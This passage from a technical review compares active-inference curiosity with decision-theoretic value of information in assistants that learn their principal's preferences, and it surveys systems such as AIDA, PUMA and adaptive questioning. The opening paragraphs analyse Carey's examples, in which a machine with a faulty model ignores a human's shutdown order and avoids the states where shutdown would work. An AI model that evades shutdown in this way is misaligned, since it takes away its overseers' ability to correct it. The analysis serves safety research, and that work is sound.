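The sign error also makes the answer model wrong. The machine predicts the human's recommendation from its own faulty reward function, under which the risky action is best for both values of $\theta$. It therefore expects the same recommendation either way, and treats "take the safe action" as a rare mistake. An active inference agent with this model would assign exactly zero epistemic value to asking for a recommendation.

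Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, and the faulty machine ignores that order too. Hard-coding the machine to obey raises the human's average result to 0.9, but the improvement disappears if the machine can avoid the states in which the shutdown order works. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failures. No answer can raise the probability of the truth if the prior sets it to zero.

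In another example, the human keeps choosing the better of two actions, but the machine's model treats both as one action, and the machine always performs the worse one. Because the model doesn't distinguish the two actions, its predictions of the human's choices always appear correct, so testing them would not detect the problem. Carey's preferred safeguard is a small, verified shutdown module that doesn't depend on the rest of the model being right.

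Hadfield-Menell and other proponents of value learning have proved that such machines benefit from human instructions if the machines' beliefs are correct. Carey's examples are consistent with these proofs but show how strong that assumption is.

### Principals who are still finding out

The choice rule also assumes that people know the value of each option. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who don't. In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses among several "arms", like those of slot machines, and learns from experience which gives the most reward. In the assistive version, the human picks an arm, but a robot intercepts the choice and may pull a different one. The human sees the reward, while the robot sees only the human's picks.

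In one set of simulations, humans using one of five learning strategies chose among four arms over 50 rounds. A robot that ignored this learning, and assumed the human already knew the best arm apart from occasional slips, did worse than no help for four of the five strategies. With a human who mostly chose the arm that had paid best so far, a robot with the correct model added 2.13 to the total reward, while one that ignored learning reduced it by 3.95. For three of the strategies, the robot that ignored learning had a worse estimate of the rewards after five picks than its prior.

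A learner's mistakes reinforce themselves. Someone who has one bad experience with a good arm may avoid it, and a robot that reads this as dislike will avoid it too, so neither finds out that the arm is good. When robots that accounted for the human's learning could either act or let the human act, they first tried the arms so that the human could see the results, then watched what the human chose, and only then acted on that choice. Similarly, if a principal has never had an evening appointment, the agent may have to arrange one before asking about it.

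Learners are still difficult to model correctly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that knowing a person will eventually learn to choose well isn't enough to recover all their preferences, because it reveals too little about how they rank the worse options. Assuming Boltzmann rationality gives guarantees, but it means assuming that the person estimates the value of every action perfectly.

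### How well the models fit people

People choose less consistently when they value the options almost equally, as the choice rule predicts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They were much less consistent when they had first called one answer "slightly better" than when they had called it "much better". Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. People changed their answers to repeated cases 6–20% of the time on average, and more often on cases they found harder.

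*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of the Bradley–Terry model, found a modest but systematic error. It analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. For example, yi-large-preview beat its close relative yi-large 65% of the time, compared with a predicted 55%. Correcting for this barely changed the overall ranking, but the error suggests that an agent choosing questions can learn more from comparing two near-copies than Bradley–Terry predicts.

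Other failures are harder to treat as noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that one person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a chatbot's stock greeting, ratings of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They conclude that people often answer without having any preference, or form one on the spot from the wording. Less consistent raters also judged content about 13 points less harmful on average, so averaging over more people would not remove the error.

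Asking the principal to confirm an answer may not help much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between chatbot responses, then sometimes showed them the one they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. If an assistant misheard its principal's answer and read back the wrong one, the principal might well say "yes".

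People also change over longer periods. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examines 3,712 American households in which the same person answered a question about financial risk in both 2007 and 2009. The second time, 41% gave a different answer. A financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some of them probably had good reason to change their answer.

Suppose the principal says "morning" in one month and "evening" in the next. An assistant that assumes preferences are fixed and answers are 90% reliable returns to even odds. If it allows a 20% chance that the preference switched in between, it is 76% sure that the principal now prefers the evening. If the principal never cared, both answers were arbitrary and the assistant should stop asking. The assistant cannot tell from the two answers alone which of these three explanations is right.

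### Learning reliability, and allowing "I don't know"

A designer can have the agent treat reliability as another unknown and infer it along with the preferences. This also reduces the risk that an agent that underrates people will stop asking. If the assistant assumes that answers are right exactly 75% of the time, its first question is worth 0.131 nats. If it thinks the principal is equally likely to be always right or to answer at random, the average accuracy is still 75%, but the question is worth 0.347 nats. The extra value is the information the answer would give about the principal's reliability once the preference was known.

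Choices reveal only the product of reliability and strength of preference, so the agent needs other information to separate the two. Ghosal and colleagues gave people known goals and estimated their reliability, $\beta$, from how well they pursued those goals. In a study with seven users, this improved learning from demonstrations that the researchers had made difficult to give. The benefit was especially large when the system chose what kind of feedback to request. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) attaches payments to the options, which provide a known scale for comparing values.

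Some systems infer more than a single reliability number. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) lets reliability vary with the question and with the features people are expected to attend to. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) built an assistant that infers a person's biases and goals together while giving advice. In simulations, it did better than an assistant that ignored the biases. They also cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot always separate biases from goals.

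Letting people say "I don't know" or "I don't mind" addresses a different problem, which is that a forced choice can hide the lack of a clear preference. Suppose the principal is equally likely to prefer the morning, prefer the evening or not care. If the principal must name a slot, and picks at random when they don't care, one answer can't change the assistant's belief that they don't care. If principals who do care name the right slot 90% of the time, an answer provides 0.245 nats of information on average. Now suppose the principal can also say "I don't mind". Principals who don't care say it 80% of the time and name each slot 10% of the time, while those who do care name the right slot 85% of the time, name the wrong one 5% of the time and say "I don't mind" 10% of the time. An answer then provides 0.540 nats on average, more than twice as much.

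The answer model has to treat ties separately from mistakes. Davidson's model, which Bakshi and colleagues use for tied votes, gives ties their own weight. They found that people called ties more often when comparing versions of the same model, yet were more decisive when they did choose, so a single reliability number could not describe both. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a richer noise model does not clearly distinguish answers with no preference behind them from answers that depend on the wording. They recommend repeating and rewording some questions to tell these cases apart.

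None of this shows why someone gave a different answer the second time. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't distinguish a considered change of mind from fatigue, and that systems should also ask people for their reasons. Those reasons may be unreliable, since Wu's participants sometimes gave reasons for choices they had never made.

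## When an informative answer is not a useful one

An active inference assistant can score a question highly even if it would book the same appointment whatever the principal replied. Sajid and colleagues present this as a strength, because an agent that seeks information "regardless of its potential to evince reward" builds a better model of its world. Decision theory has a stricter measure, the *value of information*, which is how much expected reward rises if the agent can choose after seeing an answer. It is zero if no answer would change the choice.

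Wei uses a rule that the decision analyst Ronald Howard published in 1966, in a later form that allows for unreliable observations. If $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ when the hidden fact is $s$, then

$$\text{value of information} = \underbrace{\sum_o Q(o)\,\max_a \sum_s Q(s|o)\,R(s,a)}_{\text{best expected reward with the observation}} \;-\; \underbrace{\max_a \sum_s Q(s)\,R(s,a)}_{\text{best expected reward without it}}$$

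The result is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. The same fact underlies the theorem that a machine unsure of its reward has reason to let a person switch it off.

In the appointment example, a guess is wrong half the time, so its expected loss is $0.5c$. An answer that is right 90% of the time reduces the expected loss by $0.4c$, to $0.1c$. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for a question, $k$, is below $0.4c$. With $k = 0.1$, the assistant should ask whenever $c$ is above 0.25. The epistemic value of the answer is 0.368 nats whatever $c$ is.

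### Answers that change nothing

Suppose the assistant knows that the principal wants the morning slot but not why. It gives a 0.5 chance to each of two reasons: avoiding the evening traffic and being home when school ends. The right booking is the same either way, so the value of information is zero. But an answer about the reason still provides 0.368 nats, which leaves asking with a score of 0.268 after the 0.1 penalty for asking. Booking the morning slot scores zero, because the principal will be pleased in both cases and the reaction will reveal nothing about the reason. The assistant therefore asks.

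It then asks again, because a second answer is worth 0.146 nats. If it always takes the action with the best score, it stops only when one reason has come up two more times than the other, after 2.4 questions on average. It then books the same slot it would have booked at the start.

The table compares the two measures for a question with a penalty of 0.1. The last column shows what an assistant chooses if it plans one step ahead and sees the principal's reaction to a booking.

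| Situation | Epistemic value | Value of information | Worth asking? | Assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two slots, even odds, $c=2$ | 0.368 | 0.8 | Yes | Asks |
| Two slots, even odds, $c=0.5$ | 0.368 | 0.2 | Yes | Books on a guess |
| Two reasons, same slot | 0.368 | 0 | No | Asks |
| Two slots, 95% sure of the morning, $c=2$ | 0.080 | 0 | No | Books the morning |

In the last row, the answer "evening" would leave the assistant 68% sure of the morning, so it would book the morning anyway.

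Ranking questions by epistemic value can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose the generative model includes which magazine the principal likes to read in the waiting room, with eight equally likely options. A reliable answer provides $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats, so the assistant asks about magazines before it asks the less informative question of when the appointment is.

A question that doesn't matter yet can still be worth asking. If traffic is the reason, an evening appointment at a clinic within walking distance might suit the principal next time. That answer has no value in a model that covers only today's booking, but curiosity roughly compensates for the decisions that the designer left out.

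Howard's rule can also undervalue questions if the agent applies it to one question at a time. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of the morning, with $c = 2$ and no chance to correct a mistake. One more answer is worth nothing, since even "evening" would only bring it back to even odds, which gives it no reason to change the booking. But asking once, and again only if the first answer is "evening", cuts the chance of a wrong booking from 10% to 2.8%. This lowers the expected loss from a wrong booking by 0.144, while the questions add an average loss of 0.118.

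### Looking two steps ahead

In the second row of the table, the assistant guesses when it should ask, because a one-step score includes the information gained by asking but not the better booking that follows. If the assistant plans two steps ahead, it can either ask and then book the slot the principal names, or book a slot on a guess, see the reaction and correct the booking if necessary.

| Plan | Information | Expected cost | Score, $c=0.5$ |
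|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then book | 0.368 + 0.325 | $k + 0.1c$ | 0.543 |
| Book, then correct | 0.693 + 0 | $0.5c$ | 0.443 |

Under both plans, the assistant ends up knowing everything and gains 0.693 nats, so the information terms cancel and only the costs matter. The assistant therefore asks if $k$ is below $0.4c$, as Howard's rule recommends. If leaving the appointment unbooked for a step carries a penalty, it adds to $k$. The assistant now asks whenever $c$ is above 0.25, whereas the one-step assistant asked only when $c$ was above 0.85.

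This depends on the principal's reaction revealing everything. If the assistant never sees the reaction and has to book by the second step, it asks whenever $k$ is below $0.368 + 0.4c$. The plan already counts the answer's value, $0.4c$, and the information term adds another 0.368. With $c = 0.3$, the assistant asks whenever $k$ is below 0.488, although the answer saves only 0.12.

Looking ahead doesn't prevent useless questions either. When the assistant is unsure only about the principal's reason, asking twice scores 0.314, asking once and then booking scores 0.268, and booking without asking scores zero.

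### Wei's comparison with the best possible agent

The two-step plan works because its second action depends on the answer. Many active inference agents don't plan this way, and Wei analyses how much they lose.

Wei first rewrites the problem so that the agent's state is its belief, $b$. An action's reward is its expected reward under that belief, and the agent updates its belief after each observation. The agent that earns the most reward in this problem is called *Bayes-optimal*. It gets no bonus for information and asks only when the answer is likely to lead to more reward later.

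Minimising expected free energy amounts to solving a different problem about beliefs. The reward becomes $R(b,a) + IG(b,a)$, where $IG$ is the expected information gain. The agent also plans with *open-loop* belief dynamics, so it forecasts its future beliefs as if it would never see another observation. It updates its beliefs and replans when a real answer arrives, but its plans don't account for those updates in advance.

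An open-loop assistant that considers "ask, then book" therefore expects to be at even odds when it books. It counts 0.368 nats from the answer and another 0.693 from the reaction, although it has only 0.693 nats of uncertainty to remove. It takes the same first action as the one-step assistant, so it still guesses when $c$ is below 0.85.

Wei's third agent also plans open-loop, but without the information term. This naive agent would never pay for a question, because in its plans the answer changes nothing. The main theorem limits how much reward the two open-loop agents lose compared with the Bayes-optimal one:

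$$J^* - J_{\text{naive}} \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

$$J^* - J_{\text{EFE}} \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon \;-\; \frac{C+1}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

$J$ is total expected reward, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and $J^*$ is the Bayes-optimal agent's total. $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, and $\varepsilon$ is the average information gain per step under Bayes-optimal behaviour. $C$ limits how much more often the open-loop agents meet a given situation than the Bayes-optimal agent does, and $\delta$ measures how far their judgement of actions differs from optimal behaviour.

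The two bounds differ only in the last term, which is the benefit of curiosity. This benefit grows in proportion to the planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the loss it offsets grows with the square of the horizon. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the information part of the bound is $90(C+1)\varepsilon$ for the naive agent and $80(C+1)\varepsilon$ for the curious one, which is a ninth less. Both bounds are upper limits on the loss, so the curious agent's smaller bound doesn't prove that it loses less in any particular case.

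The theorem needs strong assumptions. First, a new observation must, on average, raise the Bayes-optimal agent's expected reward by at least as much as it lowers the epistemic value by leaving less to learn. Wei suggests meeting this condition by making the differences in reward large enough. Second, the curious agent's judgement of actions must be at least as close to optimal as the naive agent's. Third, every step must provide at least 2 nats of information.

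The appointment example fails the third assumption because a question with two possible answers can provide at most 0.693 nats. Even a choice among ten equally likely slots has only 2.3 nats of uncertainty in total, so an agent learning a fixed preference could meet the requirement at most once. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and notes that in many real problems uncertainty disappears within a few steps, after which the three agents behave similarly.

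A smaller result in the same paper shows that the benefit of planning with updated beliefs is at most $\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\,IG}$, where $IG$ is the information gain. An uninformative question is therefore always useless, but an informative one may be useless too, because the result doesn't guarantee any minimum benefit.

For the choice between two slots, the information bonus of 0.368 equals the answer's value of $0.4c$ only when the penalty for a wrong booking, $c$, is 0.92. The bonus is too large when $c$ is lower and too small when it is higher. Suppose the principal is hard to reach, so that asking carries a penalty of 0.7, and $c = 2$. The answer would reduce the expected penalty by 0.8, so the assistant should ask. But asking scores −0.332 and guessing scores −0.307, so a one-step assistant that can't postpone the booking will guess.

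### Why information can distract

In an ordinary decision problem, knowing more never lowers the reward an agent can expect. But an information gain term adds a bonus for learning, which falls to zero once the agent has nothing left to learn. Wei warns that an agent with this term may be "distracted" from its task, because it gets a larger bonus while it is uncertain.

Wei also considers *active sensing*, which rewards an agent for being certain instead of for becoming certain. This removes the advantage of staying uncertain, but it wouldn't stop the agent from asking about the principal's reason. If no action changes the hidden facts, the two rewards differ over one step by the same amount for every action, so they rank the actions identically.

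Agents that follow *Sophisticated Inference* plan with the beliefs they expect to hold after each observation. Wei points out that such an agent would already be Bayes-optimal without the information term, so adding the term cannot improve its behaviour and may make it worse.

In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) tested curiosity and this kind of planning separately. In their maze, one of two places is the goal, and the agent doesn't know which. A cue reveals which one it is, but when the agent leaves the cue, it lands at a random location and has to choose its next move from there. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for the wrong place and 0.33 for a safe exit. Every agent planned three steps ahead, replanned after each step and played 100 episodes.

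| Agent | Information term | Plans depend on what it finds | Visited cue | Reached right goal | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | No | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Preferences, corrected for chance events | No | Yes | 0% | 44% | −0.12 |
| Full score, actions planned separately from states | Yes | No | 100% | 1% | −0.06 |
| Standard expected free energy | Yes | No | 55% | 12% | 0.07 |
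| Full score, actions and states planned together | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% | 0.97 |
| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes | 100% | 95% | 0.93 |

The third agent always fetched the information and did worse than it would have by taking the safe exit. An assistant built like this could ask its principal many questions without serving them any better, so the number of questions is a poor sign of how well an assistant uses the answers.

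Nuijten and de Vries's conclusion that an agent needs both ingredients holds for the six agents they tested, but not in general. By Howard's rule, the cue is worth about 0.67, the difference between a near-certain 1 and the safe 0.33. A Bayes-optimal agent would therefore visit the cue even without an information term. The first two agents ignored it because their objectives didn't count this benefit.

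Van de Laar and colleagues get a similar result with a different method. They constrain the agent's plans to treat each future observation as a definite value, which assumes that the agent will observe something. In a T-shaped maze with a cue, this agent could expect a reward in more of the simulated scenarios than an agent using expected free energy could.

### Turning curiosity down

A designer can weaken curiosity by making the prior preferences sharper, because under Wei's scaling rule, multiplying the rewards by $\lambda$ is equivalent to weighting information gain by $1/\lambda$. The question about the principal's reason then scores $0.368 - 0.1\lambda$, so the assistant stops asking it when $\lambda$ exceeds 3.68. It stops repeating the question once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.46.

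For a one-step assistant, this remedy removes the useful questions too. Asking which slot the principal wants also scores $0.368 - 0.1\lambda$, and nothing else in the score distinguishes the two questions. An assistant that plans two steps ahead and sees the reaction keeps the useful question, because the information cancels and $\lambda$ multiplies the costs on both sides of the comparison. It still asks when $k$ is below $0.4c$, as long as the penalty for not booking is large enough. Designers can therefore safely turn curiosity down only in agents that plan how to use the answers they expect.

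Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, examine the opposite risk, an agent with too little curiosity. They multiply information gain by a curiosity coefficient $\beta$, which corresponds to $1/\lambda$, and prove two guarantees for agents with enough curiosity, one about learning the truth and one limiting the total reward lost along the way. An agent has enough curiosity if, at every step, at least one available action has an information gain that, multiplied by $\beta$, at least equals the action's expected penalty.

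For the question about the principal's reason, the smallest sufficient $\beta$ is $0.1/0.368 = 0.27$, so this condition alone doesn't separate useful questions from useless ones. The learning theorem has another condition that does: the wrong hypotheses must predict outcomes less accurately, on average, than the true one. The two reasons predict the same outcomes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the assistant will ever learn which is right.

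The sufficient $\beta$ also rises as the agent learns. After two matching answers about the reason, it would be 4.8, because a third answer would provide so little information. Li and colleagues suggest raising $\beta$ when the expected information is small, to keep the agent learning, but lowering it as the agent becomes more confident, to limit wasted exploration. These suggestions conflict for an agent that is nearly sure. Both their bounds get worse as $\beta$ grows, so they advise using just enough curiosity for the information term to matter.

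Their experiments mostly follow this pattern. In a simple optimisation task with four settings of $\beta$ from 0.3 to 6, the agent earned less reward at the higher settings because it explored needlessly. When agents had to identify the source of a chemical plume, they needed a larger $\beta$ when the sensor readings were less informative, but too large a value made their estimates worse. By analogy, an assistant may need more curiosity with a principal who answers vaguely.

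In a third experiment, on allocating energy in a power grid, the agent's losses kept growing roughly in proportion to time when its estimate of what counted as a bad outcome had a constant bias. Curiosity could not fix this, and an assistant with the wrong prior preferences would have the same problem however many questions it asked.

### Disputes over the definition

All of these calculations assume that the epistemic term rewards information, but in some published agents it doesn't. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) trained neural-network agents to move shapes around an image, squares to the bottom-left corner and hearts and ellipses to the bottom-right. They tried five versions of the score and three ways of picking actions. Only agents that maximised reward, with no information term, solved the task. When the researchers added the term partway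 through training, the reward fell sharply, even with the term at 1% of its full weight.

The agent with the standard version of the term moved the shape down almost every time. The term measured the gap between the state the agent predicted and the state it inferred after looking. Because the agent minimised that gap, it did best by repeating the one action whose result it could predict. If the sign were reversed in this way, asking the principal about the two slots would score −0.468 instead of 0.268, and the assistant would prefer questions whose answers it already knew.

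Curiosity could also do little to help in this task, since the images show the shape and its position and leave little hidden. But Champion and colleagues found a related fault in a small calculation without neural networks. They compared the agent's forecast with a posterior from a different prior. As the forecast and posterior diverged, the epistemic value fell, so an agent maximising it would avoid observations that changed its beliefs.

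*Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, a later paper by Champion, Bowman and colleagues from the same group, notes that taking both distributions from the agent's own forecast prevents this fault. It then examines whether the four common formulas for expected free energy can all be derived from a single definition. Defining expected free energy as risk over observations plus ambiguity yields all four, two of them as upper bounds, but nobody has rigorously justified that definition. The definition as risk over hidden states plus ambiguity has a justification, but it yields only two of the formulas, and the one with information gain and pragmatic value isn't among them.

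The formula that rewards the assistant for asking comes from the definition that lacks a justification. Under the justified definition, which scores states, the one-step assistant preferred waiting to asking. The two definitions agree when every observation reveals the hidden state exactly, but then the agent has nothing to ask about.

The first definition also restricts what an agent can prefer, if the designer wants its preferences about states and observations to be consistent. Suppose a satisfied principal looks pleased 60% of the time and a dissatisfied one 40%. If the assistant's prior preferences give a pleased reaction a probability of 0.8, the matching preferences about states would have to give "satisfied" a probability of 2 and "dissatisfied" a probability of −1, which is impossible. A designer can avoid this problem by specifying preferences about only states or only observations.

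De Vries and colleagues derive expected free energy differently. They extend the generative model with priors that favour plans that keep many future states open, states that produce clear observations, and observations that are informative about the model's parameters. Minimising ordinary variational free energy in this extended model gives expected free energy plus a penalty for complexity. But they chose the priors to produce this result, and Millidge and colleagues similarly found that an information term has to be added separately. Raising the priors to a higher or lower power would make the agent more or less curious, so the derivation doesn't determine how much an assistant should ask.

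## Active inference systems that learn from people

A few working systems choose what to try on a person, or what to ask them, by minimising expected free energy. Their designers had to set by hand the details that the theory doesn't specify, such as which replies a person can give and how strongly the agent prefers a good reply.

### AIDA, an agent that tunes hearing aids

A hearing aid's best settings depend on its wearer and on the surrounding noise. An audiologist normally chooses them in a clinic, but they may turn out to be wrong in a restaurant. *AIDA* (Podusenko, van Erp and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that tunes the device on the spot. A wearer who can't follow a conversation taps a watch, and the agent responds with new settings. It has to choose them carefully, because ten settings with five values each allow almost 10 million combinations.

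The version they tested has only two settings, the volume of speech and the volume of background noise, each between 0 and 1. The wearer can send only a positive or negative appraisal. The agent assumes that a hidden function $v(u)$ describes how much the wearer likes the settings $u$, and that

$$P(\text{positive}\,|\,u) = \Phi(v(u))$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The agent's belief about $v$ is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over smooth functions. Under this model, an appraisal of one setting reveals a lot about similar settings and little about distant ones. The agent keeps a separate function for each kind of place, such as a train station or a bar.

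The agent's prior preferences, which Podusenko and colleagues call a goal prior, give positive appraisals a high probability. For each setting on a grid, the agent adds up how likely the wearer is to approve and how much the appraisal would reveal about $v$. It then tries the setting with the best total. Like the appointment assistant that books a slot to see what happens, AIDA experiments on its principal and observes the reaction, without ever asking a question in words.

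Podusenko and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated wearer. The wearer liked a speech volume of 0.8 and a noise volume of 0.2, and became less likely to approve as the settings moved away from those values. The agent started from a random setting and received an appraisal after each of 80 trials.

In one run, the agent at first assumed that $v$ was very smooth, so after a few rejections no setting looked promising. After the fifth trial it re-estimated the smoothness, and much of the range again looked worth exploring. It explored until trial 16, when it got its first approval, and then searched nearby. It had landed on the edge of the region the wearer liked, so its next attempt failed, and in trials 18 to 22 it tried the settings it considered most informative. A mixture of approvals and rejections followed. From trial 41 it mostly chose settings that it expected the wearer to like.

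Across 80 runs with different starting points, 66 agents got at least one positive appraisal. In those 66 runs, the first came after 37.8 trials on average (median 29.5). Someone trying to hold a conversation would hear a lot of bad sound over that many trials, and a real hearing aid has more than two settings.

### How much AIDA's curiosity contributed

The experiment has no comparison agent, so it can't show how much the agent's score helped. A rough comparison with random search is possible, but the paper's description of the simulated wearer seems to contain an error. The paper gives 0.004 as the rate at which approval falls with squared distance. At that rate, the wearer would approve of any setting more than 99% of the time, which doesn't fit the results. If 0.004 is really a variance, so that the rate is 250, the wearer would approve of a random setting 1.7% of the time. Eighty random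 tries would then produce at least one approval in about 75% of runs, compared with AIDA's 82.5%. But random search would not settle on good settings after finding them, whereas AIDA did in the detailed run.

AIDA might also have explored in much the same way without the epistemic term. In the run described above, the pragmatic term varied over a range of about 30, while the epistemic term stayed between 0 and 1. A strong preference for approval can produce exploration by itself in this task, because each rejection lowers the agent's forecast of approval for similar settings, so untried ones become the most promising.

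Real wearers would also respond differently from the simulated one, which appraised every trial. In Podusenko and colleagues' restaurant example, a contented wearer says nothing. AIDA records silence as a missing value, so it ignores this sign of contentment and learns mostly from complaints. Podusenko and colleagues note that their model can give degenerate results when all appraisals are of the same kind, so they limited its smoothness settings.

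Later work has concentrated on the surrounding technology. *Reactive Environments for Active Inference Agents with RxEnvironments.jl* (2024) presents simulation software in which a hearing aid exchanges signals with the outside world, its wearer and an agent on the wearer's phone. In *A Probabilistic Generative Model for Spectral Speech Enhancement*, Hidalgo-Araya, Trésor and colleagues (2026) redesign the whole system as AIDA-2, with separate modules for filtering sound, enhancing speech, recognising the place and modelling the wearer. They test the first two and report sound quality similar to comparable algorithms, with only 85 effective parameters. They leave learning from the wearer's appraisals to future work, and intend the small number of parameters to make it easier.

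### Choosing questions for 200 people

*Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) reports two live experiments with 200 people recruited online. The system gathered information for the researchers rather than serving the participants, so the participants were not its principals. But it had to solve the same problem of choosing informative questions for people whose answers it couldn't predict.

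In the first experiment, the system measured how much each participant knew, using up to 15 trivia questions. It assumed that a person with knowledge $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\delta$ correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with the person and the question in place of two options. The system didn't know the difficulties in advance, so it learned about both the person and the question from each answer. It always asked the most informative remaining question, and stopped when none was expected to provide at least 0.04 nats of information. This stopping rule is equivalent to a penalty of 0.04 for each question.

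The first participants had to answer almost every question, but the average across all 200 participants was 9.9 questions. As the system learned how difficult each question was, it asked the easiest and hardest ones less often because it could usually predict the answers.

To check whether the shorter test lost much information, Gautheron and colleagues replayed the method on recorded answers from people who had answered all 15 questions. The system asked 9.6 questions on average and gained 0.76 nats about each person's knowledge, compared with 0.79 from the full set. The same number of randomly chosen questions provided less information. This is good evidence that choosing questions by expected information helps, but it isn't specific to active inference. The system had no preferences among answers, so its score reduced to the one used in ordinary Bayesian experimental design.

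The second experiment did include preferences. It tried to find which of 15 questions about American history best separated people with a college education from those without, while asking each participant only five. The system preferred college-educated participants to answer correctly and the others to answer incorrectly. Each preferred outcome added $\gamma = 0.1$ to the score, and each other outcome subtracted $\gamma$.

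The best possible question could therefore beat the worst by at most 0.2 nats on preferences alone. The first answer to an untried question from a participant in a given education group provides 0.193 nats of information, as in the earlier example of morning appointments. Later answers provide less, so the system explores at first and gradually comes to choose questions mainly by its preferences. The experiment followed this pattern: weak questions appeared often at the start, and only strong ones appeared near the end.

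Gautheron and colleagues then simulated several methods 300 times each, using recorded answers from another 200 people. At best, active inference identified the right question about three times as often as a design that asked every question equally often. It also matched, and sometimes beat, two specialised methods. One was Thompson sampling, which chooses each question with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best.

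That comparison did not include a version of the active inference system without the information term. The threefold improvement shows the benefit of adapting to earlier answers, and Thompson sampling achieves much of that benefit without calculating information gain. Gautheron and colleagues expect the information term to help more when the same question reveals different amounts about different people.

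Performance also depended on $\gamma$, which sets how information is weighted against reward. Gautheron and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They took 0.1 from earlier research and give rough limits for choosing $\gamma$ in similar problems.

They recommend a safeguard that would also suit an assistant. Before each answer arrives, the system records the probability it assigns to each possible answer, so researchers can see during the experiment whether the answer model is failing. This would expose an assistant that assumes its principal is 99% reliable when the true figure is 80%. It would not catch an error like the one in Carey's example, where the machine treats two actions as one.

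### PUMA's counselling conversations

PUMA, the dialogue system that Luo and colleagues built, can do more than ask questions. It practises motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. At each turn it chooses one of 17 moves, which include asking an open question, reflecting back what the client said, giving information and suggesting a different way to see a problem. A language model then turns the move into a reply.

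PUMA's hidden user state is one of three stages: the client sees no problem, recognises a problem but has no plan, or is ready to act. After each reply, PUMA updates its belief about the client's stage and its model of how this client talks and how each move tends to affect them.

Luo and colleagues tested PUMA on clients simulated by a language model, all starting in the first stage. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, 75.9% of clients reached the third stage within 20 turns, compared with 52.0% for DIIR, the best of the other counselling systems. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83.0% and 59.0%. They also tested versions of PUMA with parts removed, using Qwen3-8B, to see what each part contributed.

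| Version | Average stages gained | Clients ready to act | Client's concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PUMA | 1.62 | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| Without expected free energy selection | 1.41 | 62.1% | 54.9% |
| Without the prior belief about the client | 1.41 | 62.1% | 56.6% |
| Without the learned client model when choosing | 1.45 | 62.1% | 63.8% |
| Without the learned model or expected free energy selection | 1.35 | 55.2% | 54.0% |
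| DIIR | 1.07 | 52.0% | 34.0% |

The fall from 75.9% to 62.1% is a difference of only four simulated clients, since the percentages match 22 and 18 out of 29. Removing any one of the three components had about the same effect on the number of clients ready to act.

None of these versions removes only the epistemic term. Removing expected free energy selection also removes the pragmatic term, so the results can't show whether seeking information about the client helped. The version in the fourth row raised slightly more of the clients' concerns than the full system, yet fewer clients became ready to act, which is a reason to doubt that finding things out is enough.

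It is also unclear how closely PUMA follows its own equation. The printed selection step prompts a language model to pick the best move, considering what it still needs to learn about the patient and what would help the patient change. The prompt includes neither a calculation of information gain nor the weights that Luo and colleagues list (0.4 for epistemic value and 0.6 for pragmatic value). The equation itself is an approximation, and it can favour a move that only makes the patient more predictable.

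The prompt's third instruction, to avoid repeating the same move, could explain part of the improvement. In Luo and colleagues' example, a parent worries about giving an inhaler to a child with asthma. DIIR and a basic counselling system both kept asking how the parent felt, and in 20 turns found only three of the parent's six concerns. PUMA began with questions and reflections, then explained that inhalers are generally safe when used as prescribed, and turned the conversation to second-hand smoke. By turn 8 the parent was ready to act. Varying the moves may have mattered more here than curiosity, since the other two systems also asked many questions.

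The simulator is also designed to reward discovering a client's concerns. A client leaves the first stage once the counsellor has mentioned 30% of the concerns in the client's profile, and each newly mentioned concern makes the client more ready to change. A counsellor that explores will therefore do well with these clients, even if real people would respond differently. Luo and colleagues use the simulator to compare systems and do not treat the results as evidence of clinical benefit.

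PUMA estimated the client's stage only slightly more accurately than a simpler method did. In annotated counselling sessions, it identified the current stage correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a language model that read the whole conversation. On a second set of real counselling transcripts, PUMA scored 63.9%, while the simpler method scored 60.2% using a model four times as large.

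### Language models that ask before writing

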